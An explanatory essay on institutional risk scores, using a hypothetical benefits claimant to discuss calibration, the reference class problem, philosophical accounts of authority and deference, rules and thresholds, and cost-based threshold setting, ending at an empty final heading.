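# Risk scores as models and as authorities: when a prediction may bind an institution

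## What is a risk score, and what happens when an institution acts on one?

A risk score is a number or band that a statistical model assigns to a person to estimate an outcome. Lenders score applicants for default, courts score defendants for reoffending or missing a trial date, hospitals score patients for sepsis, and benefits agencies score claimants for fraud or overpayment. The model is the fitted procedure that turns data about a person into the score. The idea long predates computers. In 1693 Edmond Halley tabulated the births and deaths of a small town to estimate life expectancy, and such estimates helped to price investments that paid a person a yearly sum for life. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, recounts this history.

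Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* that telling a decision-maker the risk of some incident is 80% cannot by itself improve the outcome, because only a different decision can. The official is the person who receives the score and acts on the case, such as a judge, caseworker or loan officer. Some institutions let the official weigh the score along with everything else in the file, while others specify in advance what action to take at a given score.

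### From records to action

A hypothetical benefits agency pays 10,000 claimants and wants to find out which of them it has overpaid. One claimant, Ruth, works irregular hours in a bakery and reports her wages every month. Her data go through six steps before anything happens to her.

| Step | Ruth's case | Who makes the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Her wages, rent and household details sit in the files of the agency and the tax office | The data owners, who decided which fields exist |
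| Model | A fitted procedure takes some of those fields as inputs | The modeller, in the agency or at a vendor, who picks the past cases, the inputs and the outcome |
| Score | The model returns 0.30 | Nobody at this moment; earlier choices fix the number |
| Band | 0.30 puts her in the top band with 499 other people | The agency, or a vendor whose default cut-offs the agency keeps |
| Decision rule | An instruction attaches an action to the top band | The agency's managers, within the law |
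| Action | A review, a recommendation or a stopped payment | An official, or nobody if software carries out the rule |

*Algorithmic fairness through group parities?* (Lagioia, Rovatti and Sartor, 2022) distinguishes much the same steps of assigning a score, linking a class to it, and making a decision based on that class, which is the only step Ruth sees.

The early choices are easy to overlook. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, another chapter of the same textbook, describes a system for deciding whether people with illnesses qualified for a state-provided caregiver. An assessor recorded that one person had no foot problems, because that person was an amputee. The entry was accurate but didn't help determine whether the person needed a caregiver, and the form had no other place to record the amputation.

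Modellers also have a good deal of discretion. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates error checks in SNAP, the US programme that helps low-income households buy food. Its risk model uses household size, income, deductions, shelter costs, the size of the benefit and the time since the household's last approval. The model was trained on cases from 2022 and 2023, with separate versions for small, medium and large households. It predicts whether a benefit differs from the correct amount by more than an official tolerance, which was $56 in fiscal year 2024. An $80 underpayment therefore counts the same as an $80 overpayment. That makes sense for finding cases to recheck, but an agency that used the same score to decide whose payments to stop would stop some payments that were already too low.

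When an agency buys its model, the vendor makes these choices and often supplies the evidence of the model's quality too. Raji and colleagues cite the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used hospital tool with a reported AUC above 0.80. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it, so random guessing gives 0.5. When outside researchers tested the tool on thousands of hospital patients, it missed 67% of those with sepsis and flagged too many who did not have it.

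The decision rule is an instruction that attaches an action to a score, such as "suspend payment at 0.30 or above", and the threshold is the score at which the action changes. Where to set the threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is, which the model does not estimate. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) assigns this decision to a fraud-operations manager, who settles which score bands software may approve or block and which stay with human reviewers. The manager has to consider limits on harm, confidence in the evidence, the delay before true outcomes are known, and the reviewers' workload. These considerations can conflict. For example, auditing an automated case improves the evidence for later decisions but takes reviewer time now.

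### What 0.30 means for one claimant

The agency's score is calibrated, which means that among people given a score of 0.30, about 30% have the predicted outcome. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, writes the general condition as P(Y = 1 | s(X) = r) = r for every score r. In the top band of 500 people, then, the agency has overpaid about 150 and has not overpaid the other 350.

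A model can be calibrated without distinguishing between claimants. Suppose the agency has overpaid 1,000 of its 10,000 claimants. A model that gave every claimant a score of 0.10 would be perfectly calibrated. A score in the top band is more informative, because overpayment is three times as common there as among claimants overall.

Now let the agency treat everybody in the top band as overpaid and everybody else as correctly paid. The 350 are false positives, people whom the rule flags although the outcome is absent. The 850 overpaid claimants outside the band are false negatives, people whom the rule passes over although the outcome is present. Several honest percentages describe this one result:

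- The false positive rate is just under 4%, since the rule flags 350 of the 9,000 people whom the agency did not overpay.
- The false negative rate is 85%, since the rule misses 850 of the 1,000 whom it did.
- Of the people whom the rule flags, 70% are the wrong people.

Someone defending the system would quote the 4%, while someone in the band would care about the 70%. Accuracy, the share of all claimants the rule classifies correctly, is even less helpful. It is 88% here, but a rule that flagged nobody would score 90%. *Classification* makes the same point, noting that a predictor that always forecasts no fatal traffic accident is nearly always right but has no value for assessing risk.

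The agency either has overpaid Ruth or hasn't, and none of these figures shows which. The score is an estimate from the fields the agency holds, and those fields don't distinguish the 150 people it has overpaid from the 350 it hasn't. More data can help, but only by changing the group of people with whom the agency compares her. Suppose 250 people in the top band work irregular hours and the agency has overpaid 110 of them, or 44%. Among the 250 with steady hours, it has overpaid 40, or 16%. The band as a whole is still calibrated, but Ruth's risk could be 0.30 if the agency compares her with the whole band, or 0.44 if it compares her only with others with irregular hours. She has also sent in every wage report on time for two years, and among claimants with that record the rate might be well under 0.30.

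Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hans Reichenbach wrote in 1949 that to give a probability for a single event, we "must first incorporate the case in a suitable reference class", and the case fits many such classes. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) describes the same problem in forecasting whether a woman called Alice will die within twelve months, because each group that contains her has its own death rate. Hu shows that calibrating within more groups cannot remove the problem entirely. For any model that makes mistakes, one can group the people it was mistaken about, and the scores will not be calibrated within that group. The 350 are such a group, since each of them has a score of 0.30 and the agency has overpaid none of them.

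*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026), which quotes Reichenbach's passage, disputes that this is a problem. It argues that different methods are calibrated on different sets of cases, so one can choose a method calibrated on the sets one cares about. This seems right as practical advice, and the agency could follow it by checking its scores separately for people with irregular hours. But somebody still has to decide which sets to care about, and the answer is still a rate within a set. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, takes a position in between. He finds the idea of an individual's own risk deeply problematic as philosophy, since any such number is relative to the information available, but thinks people can make good practical use of it if they keep the pitfalls in mind.

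A demand that the agency stop comparing Ruth with other people and judge her "as an individual" is hard to make precise. The textbook's chapter on legitimacy explains why, drawing on the legal scholar Frederick Schauer. A skilled driver with a red sports car resents paying for the accidents of other people with red sports cars. If she lets the insurer put a recording device in her car, she may get a lower price, but the insurer still reads her recordings by comparing them with other drivers'. She can fairly ask the insurer to take her driving skill into account.

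### Three uses of the same band

Suppose the agency uses the top band to decide which files to review first. Caseworkers check those 500 files for errors before any others, and nobody's payment changes until a caseworker finds one. The score sets the order of review but gives caseworkers little other help. As Chohlas-Wood points out about SNAP, it does not show a reviewer where in the file the error is, and a high-risk case may contain no error. The reviews mostly take staff time. One US state timed a fairly broad check at 7.5 minutes a file, and at that rate the whole band takes about 63 hours. The 350 lose little beyond some privacy and perhaps a short delay.

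Or the agency could have its software recommend to an official that Ruth's benefits be suspended. The official can override the recommendation by choosing a different action, but institutions can make this easier or harder. Raji and colleagues mention a US state law, HB463, that requires judges to follow a risk score's recommendation or record a reason for deciding otherwise.

The agency could also let the software suspend payments automatically at a score of 0.30. On the day the rule runs, 500 people stop receiving money, and 350 of them lose income because of an overpayment that never happened. They get the money back when somebody reviews their case, which may require them to notice, complain and wait.

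All three arrangements use the same model, and a validation report on it would contain the same numbers in each case. The arrangements differ in whether the score is advisory or binding. An official is formally free to depart from an advisory score. A binding score fixes the action, either because a formal rule requires it or because officials almost never depart from the score. Because of this second possibility, determining which kind of score an agency has requires counting overrides as well as reading the agency's rules.

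A score can also determine which cases an institution reviews but play no part in the decisions that follow. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) scores requests for advances on Universal Credit, the money that new claimants can ask for before their first regular payment. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an official record published in December 2025, the model uses claim data to estimate the probability of fraud, and requests labelled high-risk go to an employee, who decides whether to pay. The employee is not shown the risk rating or told that the model referred the case. The department also mixes in requests from a control group, so the employee can infer little about the risk rating from the referral alone.

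DWP describes the human decision as its ultimate safeguard and says that the model makes no automated decisions. That fairly describes the requests that the model flags, but requests from people with low scores may be approved without any human decision. The department's fairness assessment of July 2025, also titled *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), reports that flagged requests which staff later approve take a median of one day longer than requests "approved automatically".

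### Accuracy, wisdom and entitlement

People who argue about a system like this often treat three questions as one: whether the score is accurate, whether the action is wise, and whether the institution is entitled to act on the score.

Accuracy is a property of the model that can be tested against a standard of truth. DWP's assessment found its model about three times as effective as random selection at identifying fraud risk. The department counts a referral as correct when an employee then refuses the payment, so the standard is the judgement of its own staff. The assessment also found that the model flagged some age groups more often than the comparison group, and that those flags were correct less often. The department said it would retrain the model.

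Whether the action is wise depends on its benefits and drawbacks. *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025), a letter to Parliament from the department's most senior civil servant, puts the model's direct saving at under £5 million over three years, from around 7,000 requests that staff rejected. That is at most about £700 a request. The letter doesn't subtract the cost of reviewing. Whether doing three times better than chance is worthwhile depends on that cost and on what happens to honest claimants in the meantime. In the invented agency, Ruth's score of 0.30 easily justifies opening her file but may be a poor reason to stop her rent money.

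Legitimacy is an institution's entitlement to impose decisions on people, which is separate from whether those decisions are accurate or whether people are willing to accept them. Philosophers disagree about where that entitlement comes from. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* treats legitimacy as the question of whether it is morally justifiable to use an automated method in a given setting at all, and argues that this question should come before questions about fairness between groups. In one of its examples, a running coach picks a team by the colour of the applicants' sneakers. If the only supplier makes small sizes in red and large sizes in blue, and runners with bigger feet happen to be faster, the coach will reliably get a fast team by choosing those in blue. A runner in red sneakers could still reasonably object to being cut without a chance to run. Ruth may have a similar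 objection. If the law promises her a hearing before the agency stops her payments, the agency can present a well-calibrated score of 0.30 at the hearing, but it can't use the score to replace the hearing.

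## What is the difference between using a score as evidence and obeying it?

An official who uses Ruth's score as evidence considers how much 0.30 adds to everything else in her file. An official who obeys it takes the action that the decision rule attaches to 0.30, without weighing the rest of the file. Either official might suspend her payments, so a single result can't show which of them handled the case. If the rest of the file had been different but the score the same, the first official might have decided differently, while the second would have taken the same action.

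### Reasons that replace other reasons

In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's own will to someone else's. His answer depends on the kind of reason an order gives. Most theorists agree that a legitimate authority's directives give content-independent reasons, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004). These reasons come from who issued the directive, not from what it requires. If the state sets a speed limit of 55 mph, drivers have a reason to keep to 55, and they would have the same kind of reason to keep to 50 if the state had chosen that limit.

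Raz adds that such reasons are pre-emptive, meaning that they replace a person's own weighing of the case instead of being one more thing to weigh. A pre-emptive reason combines a reason to do something with a second-order reason not to act on other considerations for or against doing it. For example, a driver at a red light may be in a hurry and also fear a fine. If she treats the law as an authority, she still knows both facts, but neither affects her decision to stop.

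Pre-emption can be limited in scope. A manager's instruction to do one task first can displace an employee's view that a different sequence would be more efficient, without displacing the fact that the task is dangerous. A benefits agency could likewise tell caseworkers to ignore their hunches about who looks honest but still expect them to act on a court order.

According to Raz's normal justification thesis, roughly, A has this kind of authority over B if B would probably comply better with the reasons that already apply to her by accepting A's directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly. Authority is therefore piecemeal, so an agency's guidance could bind a new caseworker but not a veteran who does better without it.

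Philosophers distinguish theoretical authority, which gives people reasons to believe something, from practical authority, which gives them reasons to do something. A doctor's diagnosis is an example of the first, and a speed limit is an example of the second. A risk score resembles the diagnosis, and a threshold resembles the speed limit. Much of the case for binding scores relies on evidence that the scores are good, but the threshold needs its own justification, which is easy to overlook.

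### The track-record argument

*Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (Zagzebski 2014) extends Raz's account from action to belief. Zagzebski argues that if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what someone else believes than by working it out myself, I should let her belief replace my own reasons. The main reason, which Raz gave first, is that deferring partly does worse than deferring fully.

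Suppose a caseworker and a model each classify 100 files as containing an overpayment or not. The model classifies 80 correctly and the caseworker 70. They agree on 70 files and are right about 60 of them. They disagree on the other 30, where the model is right 20 times and the caseworker 10 times. Now suppose the caseworker defers to the model in half of the disagreements, without being able to tell in which ones it is right. She gets 10 of the 15 right where she defers and 5 of the 15 right where she doesn't. With the 60 they both got right, her total is 75. That is better than the 70 she gets alone, but she would have got 80 by deferring every time.

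Zagzebski also cites experiments in which subjects predict whether a red or a green light will flash. If green flashes 75% of the time, rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People tend to choose green in 75% of their guesses, so they are right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, accepts that deference can be useful but denies that the argument supports pre-emption. The caseworker could reach 80 without excluding any of her own reasons, by treating the model's output as evidence so strong that it always outweighs them. One can also do better than always following the authority, by following it except when one knows it is wrong.

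In the example, suppose the caseworker has a document from an employer in 9 of the 30 disagreements, and she is right in 8 of those 9. If she follows her own view in those 9 cases and the model's everywhere else, she is right about 87 files. Raz's version of the argument assumes that no other relevant information is available, which is usually false for an official with a file in front of her.

Exceptions can also make things worse. Each correct departure adds one correct file and each mistaken departure loses one, so departing helps only if more than half of the caseworker's departures are right. If she departs in 9 files and is right in only 3, her total falls to 77. Lackey's point therefore refutes the claim that one should always defer, but whether a particular group of officials should be trusted with exceptions still depends on how well they choose them.

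The two sides also disagree about absurd advice. Zagzebski imagines a physician who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life. She says the patient can reject this because he trusts his belief that the dose is too high more than his judgement that the physician is an authority. Lackey replies that the patient can notice the absurdity only by comparing the prescription with what he already knows, which is just weighing evidence. The dispute is still open, and *Expertise and Authority* (2019) defends the authority view against Lackey's criticisms.

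Raz answers a similar worry about rules more practically, by saying that one should look out for clear exceptions and otherwise not reconsider. This seems workable for a caseworker with hundreds of files. Without deciding every case from scratch, she can notice that the agency has recorded a bakery assistant's weekly wage as £9,000. But once the authority view allows this, a caseworker who follows it will act much as she would under Lackey's policy of following the expert except when one knows better.

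### What a good adviser has to offer

Lackey herself holds that an expert's testimony is always evidence to weigh with everything else. In a trial, her example, the two sides may call experts who disagree. Nobody tells the jurors to treat an expert's word as settling the matter, and if they had to, there would be little point in having jurors. Her earlier *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016) was more guarded, arguing that we should not make it a general policy either to add an authority's reasons to our own or to replace ours with them.

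If experts are advisers, they need to be accurate, but they should also be able to explain their view and respond to challenges. Lackey describes an oncologist, Matilda, whose competent colleague tells her that a patient has pancreatic cancer but has no time to give details. Matilda knows the diagnosis, but she isn't in a position to simply assert it to the patient as his expert, because she can't answer his questions about it. A caseworker who knows only that Ruth scored 0.30 is in much the same position when Ruth asks what is wrong with her claim.

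A bare score can be good evidence but a poor guide to what to do. Even using it as evidence requires knowing what the number means. In *Making Sense of AI Risk Scores*, Cen, Siderius and colleagues point out that a 20% chance of rain could mean that it will rain for a fifth of the day, that it rained on 20 of 100 similar days, or that two of ten meteorologists expect rain. They argue that risk scores are often ambiguous even to the people who design them, and propose that each product come with a specification of its inputs, outputs, training data and updates.

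A list of the model's inputs would show Ruth's caseworker which facts the score already includes. If the model uses irregular hours, marking Ruth down for them again counts the same fact twice. If the model doesn't use her two years of punctual wage reports, leaving them out throws away evidence. Without the list, the caseworker can't tell which mistake she is making, and she has no way to follow an instruction to "consider the score alongside other factors."

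### Lange's middle position

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, asks whether people should defer to AI systems that outperform human experts. He thinks some systems could qualify as "artificial epistemic authorities", and he examines AI Preemptionism, the view that their outputs should replace a user's own reasons. The track-record argument for this view looks especially good, since a system in a narrow domain may be very accurate and doesn't get tired.

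Lange nevertheless rejects the view, because he thinks the standard objections to pre-emption become more serious when the authority is a machine. Users who know that a system is usually right may assume that its output already reflects what they know. The system may also shape what they see, and its outputs show none of the hesitation that would warn them when a human expert was unsure. Someone who replaces her own reasons with an unexplained output also has no reasons left to examine. Lange offers these as philosophical arguments, not experimental findings, so how far they apply to a given office is an open question.

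His alternative is that an AI output should contribute to the user's reasons without replacing them. In practice, the user withholds or revisits deference in any of four situations:

- The question lies outside the domain in which someone has validated the system.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

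Otherwise the user defers, which makes Lange's proposal stricter than it first sounds. It works more like a rule with exceptions than a fresh weighing of all the evidence in every case, and that is probably an advantage for an agency with thousands of files.

An attentive caseworker can't identify all the exceptions on her own, though. She can see that Ruth has brought in a letter from the bakery, but reading one file at a time won't show her that, in the top band, the score understates the risk for people with irregular hours and overstates it for those with steady hours. Only someone who pools the results can find that error, and the agency then has to tell its caseworkers about it. Caseworkers also depend on the agency to tell them about a domain mismatch. If the agency validated its model for choosing files to review and later began using it to suspend payments, they might never hear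 that nobody had tested the new use.

Lange concludes that few current AI systems would easily qualify as authorities, because a system would need sustained accuracy in its domain, continuing checks, and some way for users to detect when an exception applies. He thinks narrow medical-imaging systems with rigorous clinical validation come closest. He also hopes that keeping people involved will preserve their skills. Lackey worries that someone who relies wholly on an authority has no need to collect her own evidence, and so has little left if she later stops trusting it. For example, an agency whose staff had stopped asking for payslips would have little evidence of people's incomes if it withdrew its model.

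### From believing a score to acting on it

Suppose the track-record argument succeeds completely, and Ruth's caseworker adopts the score as her own belief. She now believes there is a 30% chance that Ruth was overpaid, so she believes Ruth probably was not. If she followed the rats' strategy, she would also predict "not overpaid" for everyone in the band.

So even fully deferring to the score does not give the caseworker a belief that would justify treating Ruth as overpaid. The suspension comes from the decision rule and needs a separate argument.

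Under Raz's thesis, that argument would have to show that the caseworker would comply better with *all* the reasons that apply to her by following the rule than by using her own judgement. She has a reason to protect public money, but also reasons not to leave honest people without rent, to treat similar claimants alike, and to give them any hearing they are legally entitled to. A test of the model's accuracy measures only how well it predicts overpayment, so evidence that scores predict better than officials do can be only part of the case. If managers took the other reasons into account when they set the threshold, then their rule, rather than the model, might deserve deference, and the relevant track record is that of the actions taken under the rule.

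Good advice does not by itself create a duty to follow it. The philosopher Stephen Darwall imagines a financial adviser whose client would do better by following his every instruction. A client who ignores him may be foolish, but she isn't accountable to him for disobeying. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Raz could reply that deciding for oneself sometimes matters more than deciding well, as when someone chooses a present for a parent. A caseworker's situation is only loosely comparable, because she decides about somebody else's life. Still, a law that requires an official to decide can have a similar effect if its purpose is to have a person consider the claimant's case, even where a formula would make fewer mistakes.

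### Why a threshold holds where its purpose doesn't

The red sports car example draws on the work of Frederick Schauer, who also gave an influential account of rules. In his account, a rule replaces a purpose with a generalisation that is easier to apply. For example, a restaurant that wants to spare its customers annoyance puts up a "No dogs allowed" sign. The rule is over-inclusive because it keeps out quiet dogs, and under-inclusive because it lets in noisy people.

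Someone who says in conversation that dogs are annoying can add an exception when a well-behaved one walks in. A rule works differently because people have entrenched the generalisation. DeCew explains in a review of Schauer's book that an entrenched generalisation controls decisions even when a "recalcitrant experience" conflicts with its justification. If a doorman admits every quiet dog despite a "no dogs" sign, he is applying the rule's purpose and treating the sign as only a rule of thumb.

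"Suspend payment at 0.30 or above" works in the same way. Its purpose is to prevent overpayments. It is over-inclusive because it covers the 350 people in the top band whom the agency has paid correctly, and under-inclusive because it misses the 850 overpaid claimants below the band. Suppose Ruth's employer confirms every wage she reported and the rest of her claim checks out. Suspending her would no longer serve the threshold's purpose, but the threshold still gives the caseworker a reason to do it. Whether the caseworker suspends her anyway is a good test of whether the agency has a rule.

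Schauer doesn't treat over-inclusion as a defect in itself, and a restaurant may be better off with a simple sign than with a doorman who judges each dog. But score thresholds lack some features that make ordinary rules tolerable. Anyone can see whether there is a dog at the door, but Ruth can't see her own score, so she can't make sure she stays below the threshold or point out that someone has put her on the wrong side of it. And if the vendor retrains the model and her score goes from 0.28 to 0.31, she loses her payments even though the wording of the rule hasn't changed.

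### Can anyone obey a model?

One might object that a model doesn't give commands. David Enoch, another philosopher of authority, argues that to exercise authority, one must both intend to give someone a reason and communicate that intention so that the person recognises it. The agency's software has no intentions about Ruth. On this view, all the authority belongs to the agency, whose managers issued the rule, and the officials who carry it out are obeying the managers.

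The objection is right about responsibility. The agency chose to attach suspensions to scores, and it can't excuse a suspension by citing the score. But it still makes sense to talk about obeying a score.

People can defer to things that give no orders. In *Epistemic Authority*, a review of Zagzebski's book of that name, Baril notes that Zagzebski counts even thermometers and GPS systems as authorities about what to believe. Someone who reads 15 degrees on a thermometer may stop consulting her own sense of how warm the room is. A caseworker can likewise let a score replace her own assessment of a file.

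The managers' authority also doesn't mean that anyone has made a judgement about Ruth. They decided what should happen to people who score 0.30 or above, and the model gave her a score in that range. The managers never saw her file, and the caseworker was instructed not to weigh it, so none of them judged whether her payments should stop. A hospital manager who tells staff to follow a consultant's recommendation also lets someone else determine what is done, but the consultant has at least considered the patient.

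And sometimes there is no order from anybody, as when caseworkers treat a formally advisory score as settling the case.

### Four signs that officials are obeying a score

Counting how often caseworkers override a score is a start, but a low count doesn't prove that they are obeying it. If the score is good and caseworkers have little information beyond what the model uses, those who weigh it sensibly will rarely depart from it. It is therefore necessary to examine the cases where something should have led them to depart from the score. The concepts above suggest four things to look for.

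When caseworkers obey a score, contrary evidence doesn't change the result, which is the observable sign of pre-emption. The agency could compare how often caseworkers suspended top-band claimants who sent in documents contradicting its records with how often they suspended the rest of the band. If the rates are the same, the documents probably aren't making any difference. A better test would give caseworkers copies of the same file, some differing only in the score and others only in whether they include the payslips. Caseworkers who treat the score as evidence should respond to the payslips as well as the score.

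An agency that obeys a risk score makes the person disprove it. If the agency treated Ruth's score of 0.30 only as evidence, it would still have to establish that it had overpaid her, and the score alone couldn't establish that, since most people with that score are owed their money. When Ruth loses her payments unless she proves every wage report correct, the agency is giving the score more weight than it warrants. A request for documents isn't enough to show that an agency is obeying a score, because agencies ask for documents all the time. It becomes clear when a claimant can't find a payslip from eighteen months ago and loses her payments for that reason.

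Departing from the score is harder for the official than agreeing with it. It can mean extra paperwork, getting a supervisor's signature or receiving a worse appraisal. Darwall's client doesn't have to account to anyone for ignoring her adviser, so if an official must justify every departure but no agreement, the score is more than advice. Some of these burdens may be worthwhile, since writing down a reason can make a person think, but an agency that wanted careful decisions would ask for reasons for agreeing too. The burdens also make the score look more trusted than it is, because a caseworker who agrees only to protect her appraisal would do the same if the number were random.

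One sign that an institution is obeying a score is that nobody can reopen the case. Lackey objects to pre-emption partly because it shuts out future evidence as well as the evidence one already has. An institution does the same to Ruth if she finds the missing payslip a month later and nobody has the power to consider it, or if the only "review" reruns the same model on the same fields, which will return 0.30 again. Agencies must close cases eventually, so a deadline for appeals isn't a sign of obedience if a person could consider new facts before it passed.

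Here is how the signs apply to the agency's three possible uses of the top band:

| Sign | Review these files first | Recommend suspension | Suspend automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrary evidence doesn't change the result | Absent: a caseworker who finds correct wages leaves the payment alone | Compare suspensions with and without contradicting documents | Present until somebody reviews the case |
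| The person must disprove the score | Absent: the caseworker has to find an error | Present if silence leads to suspension | Present |
| Departure is costly to the official | Mostly absent: finding no error is a normal result | Depends on paperwork, time limits and appraisals | No official is there to depart |
| The case cannot be reopened | Absent: nobody has stopped a payment | Depends on whether an official can restore payments | Depends on whether a reviewer looks beyond the score |

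Even in the review-first arrangement, caseworkers obey the score about the order of the queue. A caseworker who thinks a file further down looks more suspicious still opens the top one first. Ruth loses little by this, so the agency needs little justification for it. Obedience always concerns a particular action, so a caseworker can obey the score about which file to open while treating it as weak evidence about what she will find there.

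The middle column is the only one that an outsider can't fill in from the agency's rules. Two hypothetical offices use the same software and the same manual, which describes the score as advisory. In each office, 50 flagged claimants send in payslips that contradict the agency's records. One office keeps paying 40 of them, and the other keeps paying 2. Unless the payslips sent to the second office were much less convincing, its caseworkers are obeying a score they are only supposed to weigh.

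## What does a decision need that a prediction does not supply?

A manager who knows that the agency has overpaid about 30% of the people in Ruth's band still can't tell whether to open their files, stop their payments or leave them alone. The right choice depends partly on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### Deriving a threshold

Let p be the probability that the agency has overpaid a claimant. Write C_FP for the cost of wrongly acting against someone it has paid correctly, and C_FN for the cost of wrongly leaving an overpaid claimant alone. Assume for now that correct decisions cost nothing. If the agency acts, it makes a mistake only when it had paid the claimant correctly, so over many such cases the cost averages (1 − p) × C_FP. If it does nothing, the cost averages p × C_FN. Acting is at least as good as doing nothing when

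(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN,

which rearranges to

p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The right-hand side is the threshold, t. The general principle is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost given the probabilities (Elkan, 2001, *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*). If both mistakes are equally bad, t is 0.5 (*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, 2025). So even acting whenever an outcome is more likely than not depends on a judgement that both mistakes are equally bad.

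Suppose an agency, in whatever units it likes, assigns a loss of 4 to missing an overpayment, 1 to reviewing a correctly paid claimant, and 16 to suspending that claimant's payments.

| Action | Cost if the claimant was owed the money | Threshold | Average cost of acting at 0.30 | Average cost of doing nothing at 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review | 1 | 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Suspension | 16 | 16 / (16 + 4) = 0.8 | 11.2 | 1.2 |

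Ruth's score of 0.30 therefore supports a review but is far too low to support a suspension. Across the 500 people in the band, doing nothing costs 600 (150 missed overpayments at 4 each), reviewing everyone costs 350, and suspending everyone costs 5,600.

Medical researchers use the same arithmetic in decision curve analysis, a method for judging whether a prediction model is worth acting on. As *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* explains, the method multiplies the number of false positives by t / (1 − t) and subtracts the result from the number of true positives. For reviews of Ruth's band, that gives 150 − 350 × 0.25, or 62.5, so the reviews do as much good as catching 62.5 overpayments without any false positives. For suspensions, it gives 150 − 350 × 4, or −1,250.

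The formula can also show how a decision-maker weighs the two kinds of error, given the threshold they use. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* describes a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more. His choice shows that he considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. Similarly, an agency that suspends payments at a risk score of 0.30 is acting as if wrongly stopping someone's income were less than half as bad as missing an overpayment (0.3 / 0.7 is about 0.43). Managers might approve that threshold even if they would never agree with the comparison it implies.

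Even correct decisions usually have a cost, though. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) uses a cost model, dating back to work from 1922, in which acting costs the same whether or not the person has the predicted outcome. The threshold is then the cost of acting divided by the cost of a miss. For reviews that is 1/4, or 0.25, which is still below Ruth's score. For suspensions it is 16/4, or 4, and since no probability can exceed 1, the agency should never suspend anyone. This may be closer to the truth than the first calculation, because someone the agency overpaid last year may still need this month's money for rent.

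The threshold of 0.8 also comes from comparing suspension only with doing nothing, but the agency could review the file first. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) analyzes this three-way choice for medical decisions, assuming that a manual review costs the same for everyone and is always correct. If a review costs 1, the agency should leave people alone below 0.25, review them between 0.25 and about 0.94, and suspend without review above that. Skipping reviews and suspending at 0.8 would make sense only if a review cost 3.2 or more.

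### Who decides that a wrongful suspension costs 16?

No model of overpayments can estimate these costs. The agency could collect relevant facts, such as how many suspended claimants fall behind on rent, but somebody still has to decide how one honest person's missed rent compares with an overpayment that nobody catches. With the same model and the same scores, the threshold falls to 0.6 if a manager thinks a wrongful suspension costs 6 instead of 16, and rises to 0.9 if she thinks it costs 36.

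Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, argues that people who build models to sort others into two classes can't fully avoid social value judgements by reporting probabilities and leaving the threshold to managers. The available data don't settle how to build such a model, so modellers have to make these judgements while building it. Many philosophers think that inductive risk, the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, brings social values into science generally.

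Uygun Tunc and Tunc (2025), in *Inductive Risks and Evidential Thresholds*, deny that social values must determine how much evidence scientists need before accepting a claim, partly because choosing a threshold by social values runs into the same problem of arbitrariness. Their argument concerns accepting claims, however. The agency can decide whether to stop Ruth's money without accepting or rejecting the claim that it overpaid her, but not without some view of how bad each mistake would be. Still, they have a point about arbitrariness. Calling the 16 a value judgement doesn't explain why it should be 16 and not 12, so the agency should check whether its decision survives reasonable changes to the number. Here it does, because the cost of a wrongful suspension would have to fall to about 1.7 for 0.30 to justify suspension in the simple formula.

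Many thresholds come from other sources. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) note that an organisation's budget can set them. If caseworkers have time for 500 reviews, the cut-off falls at the 500th-highest score. This is a reasonable way to plan a work queue, but it doesn't justify suspending the people in it. Liu and colleagues also mention a chart that matches scores from the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial tool used in US courts, to recommended conditions of release. Many jurisdictions include the chart in their documentation, but it's unclear how its thresholds were chosen.

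### The outcome in the records

The cost calculation assumes that p is the probability of the outcome the agency cares about. But models can only predict the kinds of outcomes that someone has recorded, and these are often different.

Courts want to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but the data they have are arrest records. Suppose 10% of the people in each of two neighbourhoods commit an offence. If police arrest half the offenders in one neighbourhood and a quarter in the other, the recorded rates are 5% and 2.5%. A model fitted to these records would rate people in the first neighbourhood as twice as risky, although people in both offend at the same rate. The model would also be perfectly calibrated, because a calibration test compares its scores with the same arrest records.

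Health insurers have a similar problem. Some programmes offer extra care to patients with the greatest medical need, and widely used tools select them by predicting their future healthcare costs. A sick person who has trouble getting care may cost little and so receive a low score. Liu and colleagues see this as a natural result of how institutions produce data. Hospitals and insurers keep detailed billing records because they need to get paid, but nobody keeps an equally convenient record of need.

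The benefits agency records overpayments, but many people would read its score as a measure of fraud. Fraud requires an intention to deceive, whereas an overpayment can happen because Ruth's employer sent in her wages late or a clerk typed the wrong figure. If 30 of the 150 overpaid claimants in her band lied to the agency, the rate of fraud in the band is 6%, and an official who takes 0.30 as the probability that Ruth committed fraud overestimates it by a factor of five. Estimates of the harm done by a wrong decision would also need revising, since accusing an honest person of fraud does more harm than asking her to repay £80.

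### Risk and the effect of acting

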